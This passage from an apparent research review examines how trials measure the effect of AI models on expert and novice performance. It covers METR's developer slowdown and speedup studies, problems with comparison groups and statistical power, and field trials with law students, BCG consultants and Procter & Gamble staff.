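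Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis omits the consequences of catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of GPT-5's failures. These consequences can easily outweigh the time saved. In the 60-minute example with w at 50%, the expert saves 14 minutes per task. If one task in a hundred contained a missed mistake that took three working days to fix, the fixes would add an average of 14.4 minutes per task, slightly more than the expert saves.

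### A trial that timed experts at work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured task times directly in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and the researchers randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to be done with or without AI.

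When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they could still use search engines. They earned $150 an hour. Most studies of expert questions limit the time and compare the quality of the answers. In this trial, the researchers compared how long the work took, and quality was held roughly constant because other developers on each project normally had to approve the code before it was added.

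Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. METR also asked economists and machine-learning researchers for forecasts, and they predicted reductions of 39% and 38% respectively.

Screen recordings show that when developers were allowed to use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 with it, the reviewing and cleanup took about 11 minutes. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, so they spent much of that time on code they then threw away.

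There was also moderate evidence that AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. This fits the idea that experts gain less where they know the most, but Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subsets of tasks.

The 19% slowdown applies to tools from early 2025 and to experts working on large projects they knew very well. Becker and colleagues said at the time that better systems might reverse it.

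### When developers no longer wanted to work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones together completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. A negative figure means tasks took less time with AI.

| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
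| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The results point to a shift from slowdown to speedup, but both new intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably sped up developers by early 2026, in most cases by more than these figures suggest. It bases this largely on conversations with participants, because it considers the trial's data unreliable.

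The main problem was that developers did not want to do half their work without AI. More of them declined to take part for this reason, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said it led them to hold back some tasks. One told METR that he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

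Withholding tasks from a trial can hide much of the time AI saves. Suppose AI halves the time for 30 out of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 70. The true saving is 15%. If developers withhold half of the 30 tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving drops to about 9%, and if they withhold all 30, it drops to zero. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

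The first trial had some of this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant writes that he did not submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The 19% slowdown may therefore be somewhat overstated, even for the tools of the time.

Timing also became harder in the second trial. Some developers started an AI agent on one task and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not easily say how long the first task had taken. Others were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

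METR is considering several other designs:

- *Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.* More people might agree to work without AI for a limited period.
- *Fixed tasks set by the researchers.* Developers couldn't hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most, but the work would be less like their own.
- *Assigning whole people to one condition.* This would reduce the selection of tasks, but the most enthusiastic users of AI would be even less likely to join, and the study would need more participants to detect the same effect.

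Question-answering studies mostly use fixed tasks, so participants can't withhold the questions they expect AI to help with most. But researchers still need specialists who will work without a model. If the specialists who rely most on models refuse, the study won't include the people who may benefit most from using one.

### How researchers can observe checking

The time spent checking answers should be compared with the number of errors corrected. Suppose an expert spends five minutes checking each of 100 answers and corrects 30% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 70% of the time, the expert corrects nine answers, or one for about every 56 minutes of checking. If the model is right 96% of the time, the expert corrects 1.2 answers on average, or one for about every seven hours. Few studies collect the data needed to calculate the time per correction for real experts.

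| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time between the model's answer and the final answer | The most time that checking could have taken | Whether the person was checking, writing or distracted |
| Sources opened | Whether the person looked for outside evidence | Whether they read it, and any checking from memory |
| Edits to the model's answer | Changes the person made | Checks that found nothing wrong |
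| Chat logs | Follow-up questions and objections | Silent reading and work outside the chat |
| Screen recordings | Minutes spent on each visible activity | Attention and thought |

Counting edits is a particularly poor way to measure checking when the model is good. If the model is right 96% of the time, a perfect checker changes only 4 answers in 100, which is hard to distinguish from accepting everything. The time experts spend after seeing the model's answer is more useful if researchers compare it between correct and incorrect answers. Experts who take longer on the incorrect ones have probably noticed something wrong, even if they end up accepting them.

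Becker and colleagues' recordings are the most detailed time records described here. The researchers labelled 143 hours of video by hand, at a resolution of about ten seconds, and distinguished reviewing AI output from writing code, prompting and waiting. They kept 84 hours after dropping recordings with problems, such as a length that differed by more than 20% from the time the developer reported.

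Estimating time from logs requires far fewer resources. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It estimated how long each person worked by counting every 10-minute window in which they typed at least one message. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Dividing the second figure by the first gave time-savings factors from about 1.5 to 13.

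METR calls these figures a soft upper bound. People use the agent where they expect it to help, and they would otherwise have skipped some of the work they do with it. In a check against 34 human estimates, the model's estimates of how long the work would take without the agent were usually longer than people's. Epoch AI made a similar estimate for engineers using OpenAI's Codex and also treats the result as an upper bound.

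Counting only windows with a typed message can also leave out time spent checking. If someone sends a message at 10:00, reads the resulting code and replies at 10:35, the log counts two 10-minute windows, or 20 minutes. The longer people spend checking without typing, the more this method can overstate the time saved.

Logs and recordings show how people spent their time but not what they were looking for. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) watched ten scientists check a model's answers to questions about the scientists' own papers. Without guidance, the scientists noticed wrong or incomplete answers. A structured list of 20 kinds of error appeared to help them find problems they had overlooked, particularly subtle fabrications and faulty citations.

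These scientists had an unusual advantage because they were checking answers about papers they had written. In an earlier phase of the project, one expert saw that an answer about equipment tests had the sequence of events wrong, while a model developer noticed only that details were missing. A scientist checking an answer about someone else's paper would have to look up more and would probably miss more. The study is good evidence that experts overlook some kinds of error even when they know the material well, but it was not designed to measure how much each extra minute of checking improves accuracy.

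### Why people's own estimates are weak evidence

Asking experts how much time a model saved them is easy, but to answer, they have to imagine doing the same work without it. The developers in METR's first trial were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times both with and without AI. Yet even after weeks of practice, they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. The graders who estimated how many working days Anthropic's biology teams had saved faced a similar difficulty.

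People's reports of their checking are no more reliable than their reports of time if there is no record to compare them with. In the same trial, 75% of developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. The screen recordings show how long they spent reviewing the code, but not whether they took in each line.

Survey answers also depend on how people interpret the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. Both answers could be honest, because a researcher might use AI to build in an hour a chart that would have taken a day but has little value.

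METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the earlier mistake. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. The sample was also not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

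AI developers use such estimates to judge how much their models speed up research. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and concluded that a staff survey in the report gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR cited the sample size, the wording and framing of the questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, Anthropic's employees were estimating in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR investigated the company and found that its models' benchmark scores had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort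 into them and individual gains don't translate directly into progress for the whole company.

The two figures measure different things, so the 1.9 figure doesn't prove the 12 wrong. If someone becomes 12 times as fast at half of their work and no faster at the other half, they finish all of it only about 1.8 times as fast.

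## How study design changes the measured gain

Trials of people using a language model have found results ranging from a fivefold improvement among novices on virology questions to a 19% slowdown among software developers. The trials differed in their people, tasks and models, but also in their design, which can create or hide a gain on its own. The table compares ten experiments. "Unclear" means that chance could easily explain the difference.

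| Experiment | Participants | Comparison group could use | Model | Task | Time allowed | Uplift | Complementarity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, diagnosis | 50 doctors | Web and medical references | GPT-4 | Six written cases | 1 hour in total | Unclear | Probably negative |
| Goh, treatment | 92 doctors | Web and medical references | GPT-4 | Five cases in stages | 1 hour in total | Positive | Unclear |
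| Everett | 70 doctors | Web and medical references | GPT-4 with special instructions | Goh's six diagnosis cases | 1 hour in total | Positive | Unclear |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists | Web | GPT-4, research version | Five written biology tasks | 5 hours in total | Positive but disputed | No AI-alone score |
| Anthropic, virology | 18 biologists | Web | Claude Mythos Preview | One long protocol | 16 hours | Positive | Unclear |
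| METR, first trial | 16 developers | Web | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Their own coding tasks | No limit | Negative (slower) | No AI-alone score |
| Zhang | 57 novices | Web without AI summaries | Several models from 2025 | Eight biology tests | Up to 13 hours a task | Positive on seven tests | Negative on most tests |
| Bowman | 5 lay people per task | Nothing | Anthropic chatbot from 2022 | Exam and story questions | 5 minutes for stories | Positive | Positive |
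| Recchia, conversation | 192 lay people | Nothing | OpenAI model | Questions with two options | 7 minutes a question | Positive | Negative |
| Recchia, web research | 116 freelancers | Web | GPT-4 | Questions with two options | About 20 minutes a question | Unclear | Unclear |

GPQA and the Virology Capabilities Test are missing because nobody seems to have published scores for specialists who used a model on them.

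Bowman's small study is the only one in which people with a model clearly beat the model alone. Likely reasons are that the model was weak, which left people a third of the questions to correct, and that participants received feedback after each question. The weak comparison group, which had no web access, can't explain the result. Because the model alone beat unaided people, the complementarity gain is T − A, which doesn't depend on H, so a weaker comparison group raises only the uplift.

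Recchia's two experiments show how much the uplift can depend on people's scores without the model. The model scored 75% in both, but the uplift was 16 points for people who could look nothing up and practically zero for those who could search the web. The experiments differed in other ways too, so web access may not explain the whole change. But people who already score 73% without the model can gain little from one that scores 75% unless they can also correct its mistakes.

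Design also affects how precisely researchers can measure a gain. Goh's diagnosis trial and Everett's trial used the same cases and scoring. Goh compared two groups of doctors, and the confidence interval for the uplift was 12 points wide. Everett compared scores from the same doctors, those in the AI-second group, before and after they used the model. Differences in ability between doctors therefore mattered less, and the interval was under 6 points wide with a similar number of people. The same true uplift could be statistically significant in one such trial and not in the other. However, Everett's design also counts any improvement from taking a second look at a case as part of the model's uplift.

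### What the comparison group may use

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 16 practitioners described problems they had met when running trials of people using language models. They reported that what comparison groups may use varies widely, from basic web search to other software or human experts. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI assistants, so a gain is always relative to some earlier tool.

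Suppose specialists score 70% with a new model. The same result can then support very different figures for uplift.

| Comparison group uses | Invented score | Uplift | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 35 points | How much does the model add to what people remember? |
| Web search with AI features blocked | 50% | 20 points | How much does it add to searching as people did before chatbots? |
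| Web search as it now comes | 56% | 14 points | How much does it add to what anyone can use free of charge? |
| A colleague in the same field | 60% | 10 points | Is it better than asking someone? |
| Last year's model | 66% | 4 points | Is it worth upgrading? |

Comparing experts who use a model with experts who have no resources suits a closed-book exam, but it exaggerates the benefit for a doctor who already has a medical reference open. Help from a colleague is a demanding comparison, but it is hard to standardise because the result depends on who the colleague is. None of the ten experiments used colleagues or an earlier model as the comparison.

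Comparing a new model only with last year's can hide a large cumulative gain, although last year's model is the natural baseline for deciding whether a new release creates additional risk. If every release adds 4 points to people's scores, five releases add 20 points, but no single study would find a large change. One of Paskov's interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. Detecting a gain of 4 points also takes about 25 times as many people as detecting one of 20, other things being equal.

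The two rows for web search differ because search engines now show AI-written answers, so a "web-only" group can have some AI help. Zhang's team and OpenAI both barred these answers. This makes the comparison clean, but fewer and fewer people search without them. Leaving them on is more realistic, but the measured gain is then only what a chatbot adds to a search engine's AI. Either choice is defensible if the researchers report it. If a paper gives only "internet access" as the condition, readers can't tell whether the 20-point or the 14-point figure applies.

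### Controls who use AI anyway

Control groups are harder to enforce than in drug trials because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. If a quarter of the controls secretly use a model and benefit as much as the assisted group, a true uplift of 20 points will be measured as 15. Controls can also pick up useful methods from assisted colleagues, especially when participants share a laboratory or hospital.

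Paskov's interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking websites, scheduling the two groups at different times and monitoring the controls. Some also proposed an amnesty after the study, in which participants could admit to using AI without penalty and the researchers would exclude their data. But excluding these data can introduce a new bias. If the controls who cheated were those who found the questions hardest, the remaining controls are stronger than average and the measured uplift is too small.

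*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a different main analysis, called intention to treat, which keeps all participants in their assigned group, whatever they did. A second analysis estimates the effect on people who followed their assignment. In its simplest form, it divides the difference in scores by the difference in the share of people who used AI. Suppose the assisted group scores 10 points higher, and 80% of it used the model, compared with 10% of the controls. The estimated effect of using the model is 10 / 0.7, or about 14 points. This assumes that being in the assisted group affects scores only through use of the model.

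A hospital deciding whether to buy access should expect a gain nearer 10 points, because some of its doctors will ignore the chatbot too. The 14-point gain is more relevant to a doctor who intends to use it.

### What the assisted group really gets

Developers can update a model during a study without telling anyone. One of Paskov's interviewees noticed, while preparing an experiment, that a public model had begun to refuse more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison may still be fair, but the result covers more than one version of the model. If only some participants get the new version, the assisted group has received two different treatments. The AI-alone run also has to use the same version, because otherwise the complementarity gain compares people using one model with a different model. Researchers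 can record the version, but only the developer can keep it available for the length of the study.

Whether to keep a model's safeguards on also depends on what the study is meant to measure. A trial with the usual safeguards shows what the public can get from the model today, while a trial without them shows what someone might get by evading them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that results obtained only with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if users got around them. If the safeguards are off when the model is tested alone but participants meet refusals, r, the rate of correct final answers where the model is right, falls even though nobody has rejected a good answer.

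People's skill with AI also varies. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift from someone who had never used a chatbot, and possibly much more from the same person after six months of practice. *Principles and Guidelines* advises measuring experience with AI before assigning people to groups, and balancing the groups on it. This keeps one group from getting most of the skilled users, but researchers still have to choose which level of skill to study. A trial of ordinary doctors estimates the current benefit, while Anthropic's pairing of biologists with skilled model users may come closer to the benefit in a few years, when more scientists know how to use the tools.

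Testing whether skilled users gain more takes many more people than testing whether people gain on average. Researchers have to estimate the gain separately in each half of the sample and subtract one estimate from the other. Detecting a difference as large as the average gain therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting the average gain itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many. Goh's comparison of frequent and infrequent chatbot users had only 21 people in the smaller group, so it had little chance of showing whether one group gained more.

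### Effort and expectations

Participants always know whether they are using a chatbot. Those with one may try harder because they expect to do well or because the tool is new to them. Those without one may lose motivation, or work harder to prove that they don't need it. Lost motivation in this group inflates the measured uplift and extra effort reduces it, so researchers can't assume that the bias is always in the same direction.

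Paying for correct answers encourages everyone to try, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat by secretly using AI. Paskov and colleagues note that this may be less of a problem when little depends on performance.

It is easier to hide the condition from graders than from participants. Graders can receive the answers in random order, without names or formatting that reveals the source, and multiple-choice questions need no judgement. This keeps graders' expectations from affecting the scores, but participants' expectations can still affect their answers. Their confidence in the tool is part of the effect if the study is meant to measure what happens when a hospital introduces a chatbot, but a source of error if the aim is to isolate the model's own contribution.

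### Leaked answers and near-perfect scores

Leaked answers can bias the uplift in either direction. If the questions and answers were in the model's training data, the assisted group benefits from answers the model has memorized, and the uplift will be smaller on new questions. Goh's diagnosis cases avoided this problem because they were unpublished. If the answers are on a public website, the web-only group can find them too, which reduces the uplift. Zhang's study had this problem because it used questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

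The gain from human correction is harder to detect when the model makes almost no mistakes. Suppose people correct half of a model's errors without spoiling any right answers. If the model scores 70% alone, they raise the score to 85%, and a study needs about 120 independent answers in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model scores 96% alone, they raise it to 98%, and the study needs about 1,140 answers in each condition, nearly ten times as many, even though people corrected the same share of errors.

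The comparison group can also score too high for a study to show much gain. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten people with no laboratory experience a three-day task that involved putting a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria. All had the internet, and half also had OpenAI's o1. The people without AI mostly managed the task, though an expert helped anyone who got stuck, and the researchers concluded that it was too easy to reveal much uplift. They suggest making such tasks harder with tighter time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples.

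Choosing tasks that unaided people fail at would leave more room for uplift, but it also gives researchers considerable control over the size of the gain. Such tasks will tend to produce a large gain, just as GPQA's selection rule produced a large gap between experts and novices. A study of complementarity, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone, also needs questions that are hard for the model.

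### Attempts at common rules

STREAM is a checklist of what developers should report about chemical and biological tests of their models. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It mainly covers tests of models alone, with preliminary guidance on human studies in an appendix, and is meant for assessing the quality of the report, not the test. Under STREAM, developers who compare a model with people should describe who the people were, how they were recruited, what conditions they worked under and how their test differed from the model's. OpenAI gave hardly any of this information for its experts' score of just under 70% on GPQA Diamond. STREAM also recommends that developers state which result would have changed their conclusion.

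*Principles and Guidelines*, published in May 2026, makes 33 recommendations that cover trial design as well as reporting. It proposes dropping the label "human uplift study" because "uplift" implies an improvement and doesn't describe the method. Researchers would instead name the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. Paskov and colleagues also call the label a misnomer, citing METR's slowdown, but keep it because it is in common use. The new wording would also help in practice because researchers can't easily name the comparison without deciding whether the control group had AI summaries.

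The framework's 33 recommendations don't include testing the model alone, so researchers could follow all of them and still have no AI-alone score. According to the framework, nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research.

The interviews by Paskov and colleagues list problems and possible solutions but don't set rules. The interviewees had worked on 16 studies, three of which they did not expect to publish, so they could describe difficulties that rarely appear in print. Only one interviewee came from an AI company. The interviews can't show how common each problem is. For example, it remains largely unknown how many control participants secretly use AI.

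Gupta and colleagues proposed a further distinction in July 2026, as part of a framework for deciding whether a model gives non-experts dangerous help:

- *Generative uplift* is the gain when people use a model to create a plan from scratch. The researchers measure it by comparing people who had the model from the start with others who worked without it.
- *Revisionist uplift* is the gain when people use a model to improve a plan they already have. The researchers measure it by comparing the same people's work before and after they get the model.

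The distinction between generative and revisionist uplift also applies to studies of experts. In Everett's study, the AI-first group's gain (9.9 points) was close to generative uplift, and the AI-second group's gain (6.8 points) was revisionist uplift. In Gupta's trial of 527 non-experts, the two kinds of uplift moved in opposite directions in at least one field, so a study that measures only one of them can mislead.

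Gupta's decision rule requires the gains on new plans and on existing plans each to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring range. This guards against false alarms, but a model that helped people greatly with new plans and not at all with existing ones would not meet it. That seems wrong for a safety decision, since someone seeking dangerous help needs only one of the two.

### How strong the statistical evidence should be

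The studies that Paskov's interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size, split into two equal groups, has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.53 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. Vaccaro and colleagues found an average effect of that size for people using generative AI. Detecting the average effect for doctors in Feuerriegel's review, 0.20, would require a trial about seven times as large.

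For novel claims about cause and effect, *Principles and Guidelines* asks for a significance level of 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. Its reasons are that early studies set precedents, that researchers can analyse their data in many ways, and that companies and governments may act on the results. It would allow a less strict level for direct replications and very large preregistered trials. The table shows roughly how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect.

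| True effect (standard deviations) | At the 5% level | At the 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 | 670 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 170 |
| 0.53 | 56 | 95 |

Judging by their published intervals, several main results would pass the stricter test, including the gain in Goh's treatment trial, both gains in Everett's trial and the overall gain for Zhang's novices. METR's 19% slowdown would fail it, as would the benefit of the traffic-light warnings for doctors and the gain in Goh's treatment trial after adjustment for answer length. Under the guidelines, researchers would call such results suggestive rather than dismiss them.

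A strict significance level does little good if trials stay small. According to the guidelines, a study with 30 people per group has less than a 20% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.4. The chance is about 10% at the 0.005 level and about a third at the 0.05 level. To pass the stricter test, such a study would have to find an effect of at least 0.72, almost twice the true one, so every published success would overstate the effect.

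Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for this kind of study, because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They recommend that researchers instead record in detail what people do, including the number and type of their mistakes. In early sessions, for instance, a version of ChatGPT that used video and speech gave volunteers instructions to press red buttons on equipment that had none. A significance test would not have revealed this problem, which a developer can act on immediately.

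In their study, three of the five people with o1 completed the task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, random assignment would produce a split at least this favourable to o1 about 26% of the time. Watching the participants closely can suggest how o1 might have helped, but it can't establish that it did. Differences between people are also a reason to randomise more participants, because those differences tend to average out in larger groups.

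Romero-Severson and colleagues want larger studies, but their rule for choosing the sample size is weak. They suggest dividing one by the probability that a determined person would give up after a failure, so a probability of 1% would mean recruiting 100 people. They justify this as a way to detect successes that occur about 1% of the time, but the rate at which people give up is different from the rate at which they succeed. And at a 1% success rate, a sample of 100 people would have only a 63% chance of including at least one success.

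They also argue that these studies aren't currently used to make yes-or-no decisions. Gupta's trial is a counterexample, since it had set thresholds and Amazon changed its model after the results in one field exceeded them. When a decision does depend on a threshold, the consequences of the two possible errors matter more than a universal significance level. A hospital about to spend money on a chatbot has good reason to want strong evidence of a benefit. For a safety team, missing a real effect is the more serious error, so it should look at the upper end of the confidence interval to see how large a gain the study hasn't ruled out.

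The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. The 33 recommendations include collecting chat logs, screen recordings and interviews, and Romero-Severson's team wants well-defined measurements at every stage of a task. When laboratory work is expensive and involves only a few novices, the best use of the data is probably to describe it in detail.

Low statistical power is a much weaker objection to studies that use knowledge questions, because each expert can answer many questions with a model and many without one. Suppose 20 virologists each answered 20 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test in each condition, with the questions assigned at random. If the benefit varied between virologists with a standard deviation of 10 points, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of about 14 points at the 0.005 significance level. Virologists whose scores rose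 from 22% to o3's 44% would have a larger gain, of 22 points.

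## Whether the gains carry over to other fields and to practical work

A good trial of virologists would show how much a model helps them answer virology questions, but the gain might be smaller for lawyers, or for the same virologists when they plan or run an experiment. A gain might carry over to another field, to open-ended work with no single right answer, or from answering questions about a task to carrying it out, and the evidence is different for each.

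### The pattern across fields

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. The participants ranged from doctors to students and crowd workers, and every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, but this average combines two opposite results.

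| Standard deviations | AI better alone | People better alone |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Complementarity gain | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |

Part of this pattern is built into the comparison. In over 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so anyone who ignored the AI kept their unaided score. When people outperform the AI, uplift and complementarity gain are identical. When the AI outperforms people, they have to close the whole gap before there is any complementarity gain. On these averages, the AI was ahead by about 1.28 standard deviations (0.74 + 0.54), and people made up roughly 58% of that.

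Arithmetic is only part of the explanation, though, because an AI less accurate than the people using it could have misled them, but on average it helped. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are more accurate than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it.

The 2024 review covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the AI systems in it predate current models. The complementarity gain also varied by type of AI and year of publication, and the averages may therefore not apply directly to a frontier model.

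In a 2026 review that covers only generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues also found that uplift is larger when the AI is stronger than the person using it, but the two reviews' findings differ on some other features.

| Feature | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between options, or creating something | Complementarity gain of −0.27 for choosing and 0.19 for creating | AI's lead over people is larger when choosing |
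| People and AI do separate parts of the task | Only four results, no clear effect | Larger uplift and complementarity gain |
| AI explains its answer | No clear effect | Larger uplift |
| Type of participant | No clear effect | Crowd workers gain less than others |

The result for explanations may be less encouraging than it looks, because Kim and colleagues found that explanations can make people accept more of a model's answers, right or wrong. When the model is more accurate than the person, accepting more of its answers is usually enough to raise uplift.

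These comparisons are exploratory. Nobody assigned the features at random, and studies that share one feature often share others. The 2026 review includes only peer-reviewed papers, which appear well after the models they test. It found signs that small studies report larger uplifts, a pattern that would also appear if researchers were more likely to publish successes.

### Law students and a reasoning model

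In early trials, GPT-4 did little to improve the quality of legal work. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) compared students' law exam results with and without GPT-4, which raised scores on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), a randomised trial with more realistic tasks, found only slight and inconsistent gains in quality, though students worked much faster with GPT-4.

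In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with two newer tools: o1-preview, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources and uses them in its answers. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students from the universities of Michigan and Minnesota each did six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, and the researchers randomised which tool went with which task.

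Both o1-preview and Vincent significantly improved the quality of the work. Productivity rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by 50% to 130%. The analysis was deeper with o1-preview, while Vincent did not increase the number of hallucinations (false statements or invented sources).

A finding that a model doesn't help can apparently become outdated quickly. The GPT-4 trials used different students and tasks, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the model alone, but it is in the direction we would expect from a stronger AI, based on the meta-analyses.

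The trial shows that the gains carry over to law for students partway through their professional training. It had no AI-alone condition, so it didn't test whether students using AI do better than the AI alone. Practising lawyers might gain less than students.

A newer trial gives some reason to expect this. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60% among about 100 students. But according to TaxProf Blog, using AI early tended to improve weak first drafts and make excellent ones worse. Some of that might happen without AI, because a draft that was excellent partly through good luck will tend to get worse in the next version, and one that was poor partly through bad luck will tend to improve. Only a comparison with similar drafts revised without AI can separate the effect of luck from the effect of the model.

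### Consultants on two kinds of task

Many professional tasks have no answer key, and a single project can include work that a model does well and work that it does badly. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* tested both kinds of work with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The "jagged frontier" of the title is the boundary between what a model can and can't do. It is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person may lie on opposite sides.

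The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus an overview of how to write good prompts. About half of the consultants did 18 short tasks involved in developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had tested these tasks to confirm that GPT-4 could do them well.

The other half had to say which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers built the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone simply gave it the instructions and the data.

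| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

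GPT-4 made consultants faster in both halves of the experiment, but in the brand case they were less often right.

Unlike the trial of planted errors among doctors in Pakistan, the brand case had an unaided group, which was right 84% of the time. If GPT-4 gave a wrong answer to everyone who asked, the assisted scores of 71% and 60% directly measure o, the rate of correct final answers where the model is wrong. On that assumption, wrong advice lowered the consultants' accuracy by 14 to 24 points. But some consultants may have prompted GPT-4 well enough to get the right answer, in which case o was lower and wrong advice did more damage.

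Consultants who received the overview of prompting did slightly better on the shoe tasks and apparently worse on the brand case, although chance could explain the 11-point difference on the case. One possible reason is that learning to prompt makes people trust the output more without making them better at checking it. These consultants also spent the least time on the case.

Wrong answers also became harder for a reader to recognise. Graders who didn't know the correct recommendation scored each argument for coherence. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored about 7 and correct ones written without it scored about 6, so a manager who judged the reports by how well they read would tend to prefer the wrong ones.

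The size of the loss is weak evidence of how often such losses occur. The researchers chose one task on which consultants did well and GPT-4 failed, and 18 on which it succeeded. A different task would have produced a different loss, and a current model might solve this one. Models can do many more tasks than they could in 2023, but a consultant still can't tell in advance whether a model will succeed at a new one.

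#### Whether the best people gain less

Consultants given GPT-4 improved on the shoe tasks whether they had scored in the top or bottom half on a first task without AI, but the bottom half improved more. This comparison leaves out the consultants without AI, so luck on the first task could explain part of the difference, as with the legal drafts.

The same paper describes a sharper contrast in Choi and Schwarcz's law exams, where the weakest students improved greatly with GPT-4 and stronger ones did worse. But it also cites a study of small businesses in Kenya in which high performers benefited from AI advice and low performers did worse. It is therefore unclear whether experts would benefit. A strong performer has less to gain from average advice, but may be better at recognising which parts of it are useful.

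### Product developers at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a field experiment with 791 professionals at the household goods company Procter & Gamble. Each spent a day between May and July 2024 developing ideas for real problems in their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Those with AI also received an hour's training in how to use it.

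Expert graders rated the proposals without knowing which came from pairs or which were written with AI. Compared with individuals working without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI (GPT-4) 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it.

The results don't show that AI helps most outside a person's core expertise. The researchers separated employees who regularly develop new products from those who do so less often. The table gives the gain over individuals without AI in the same category.

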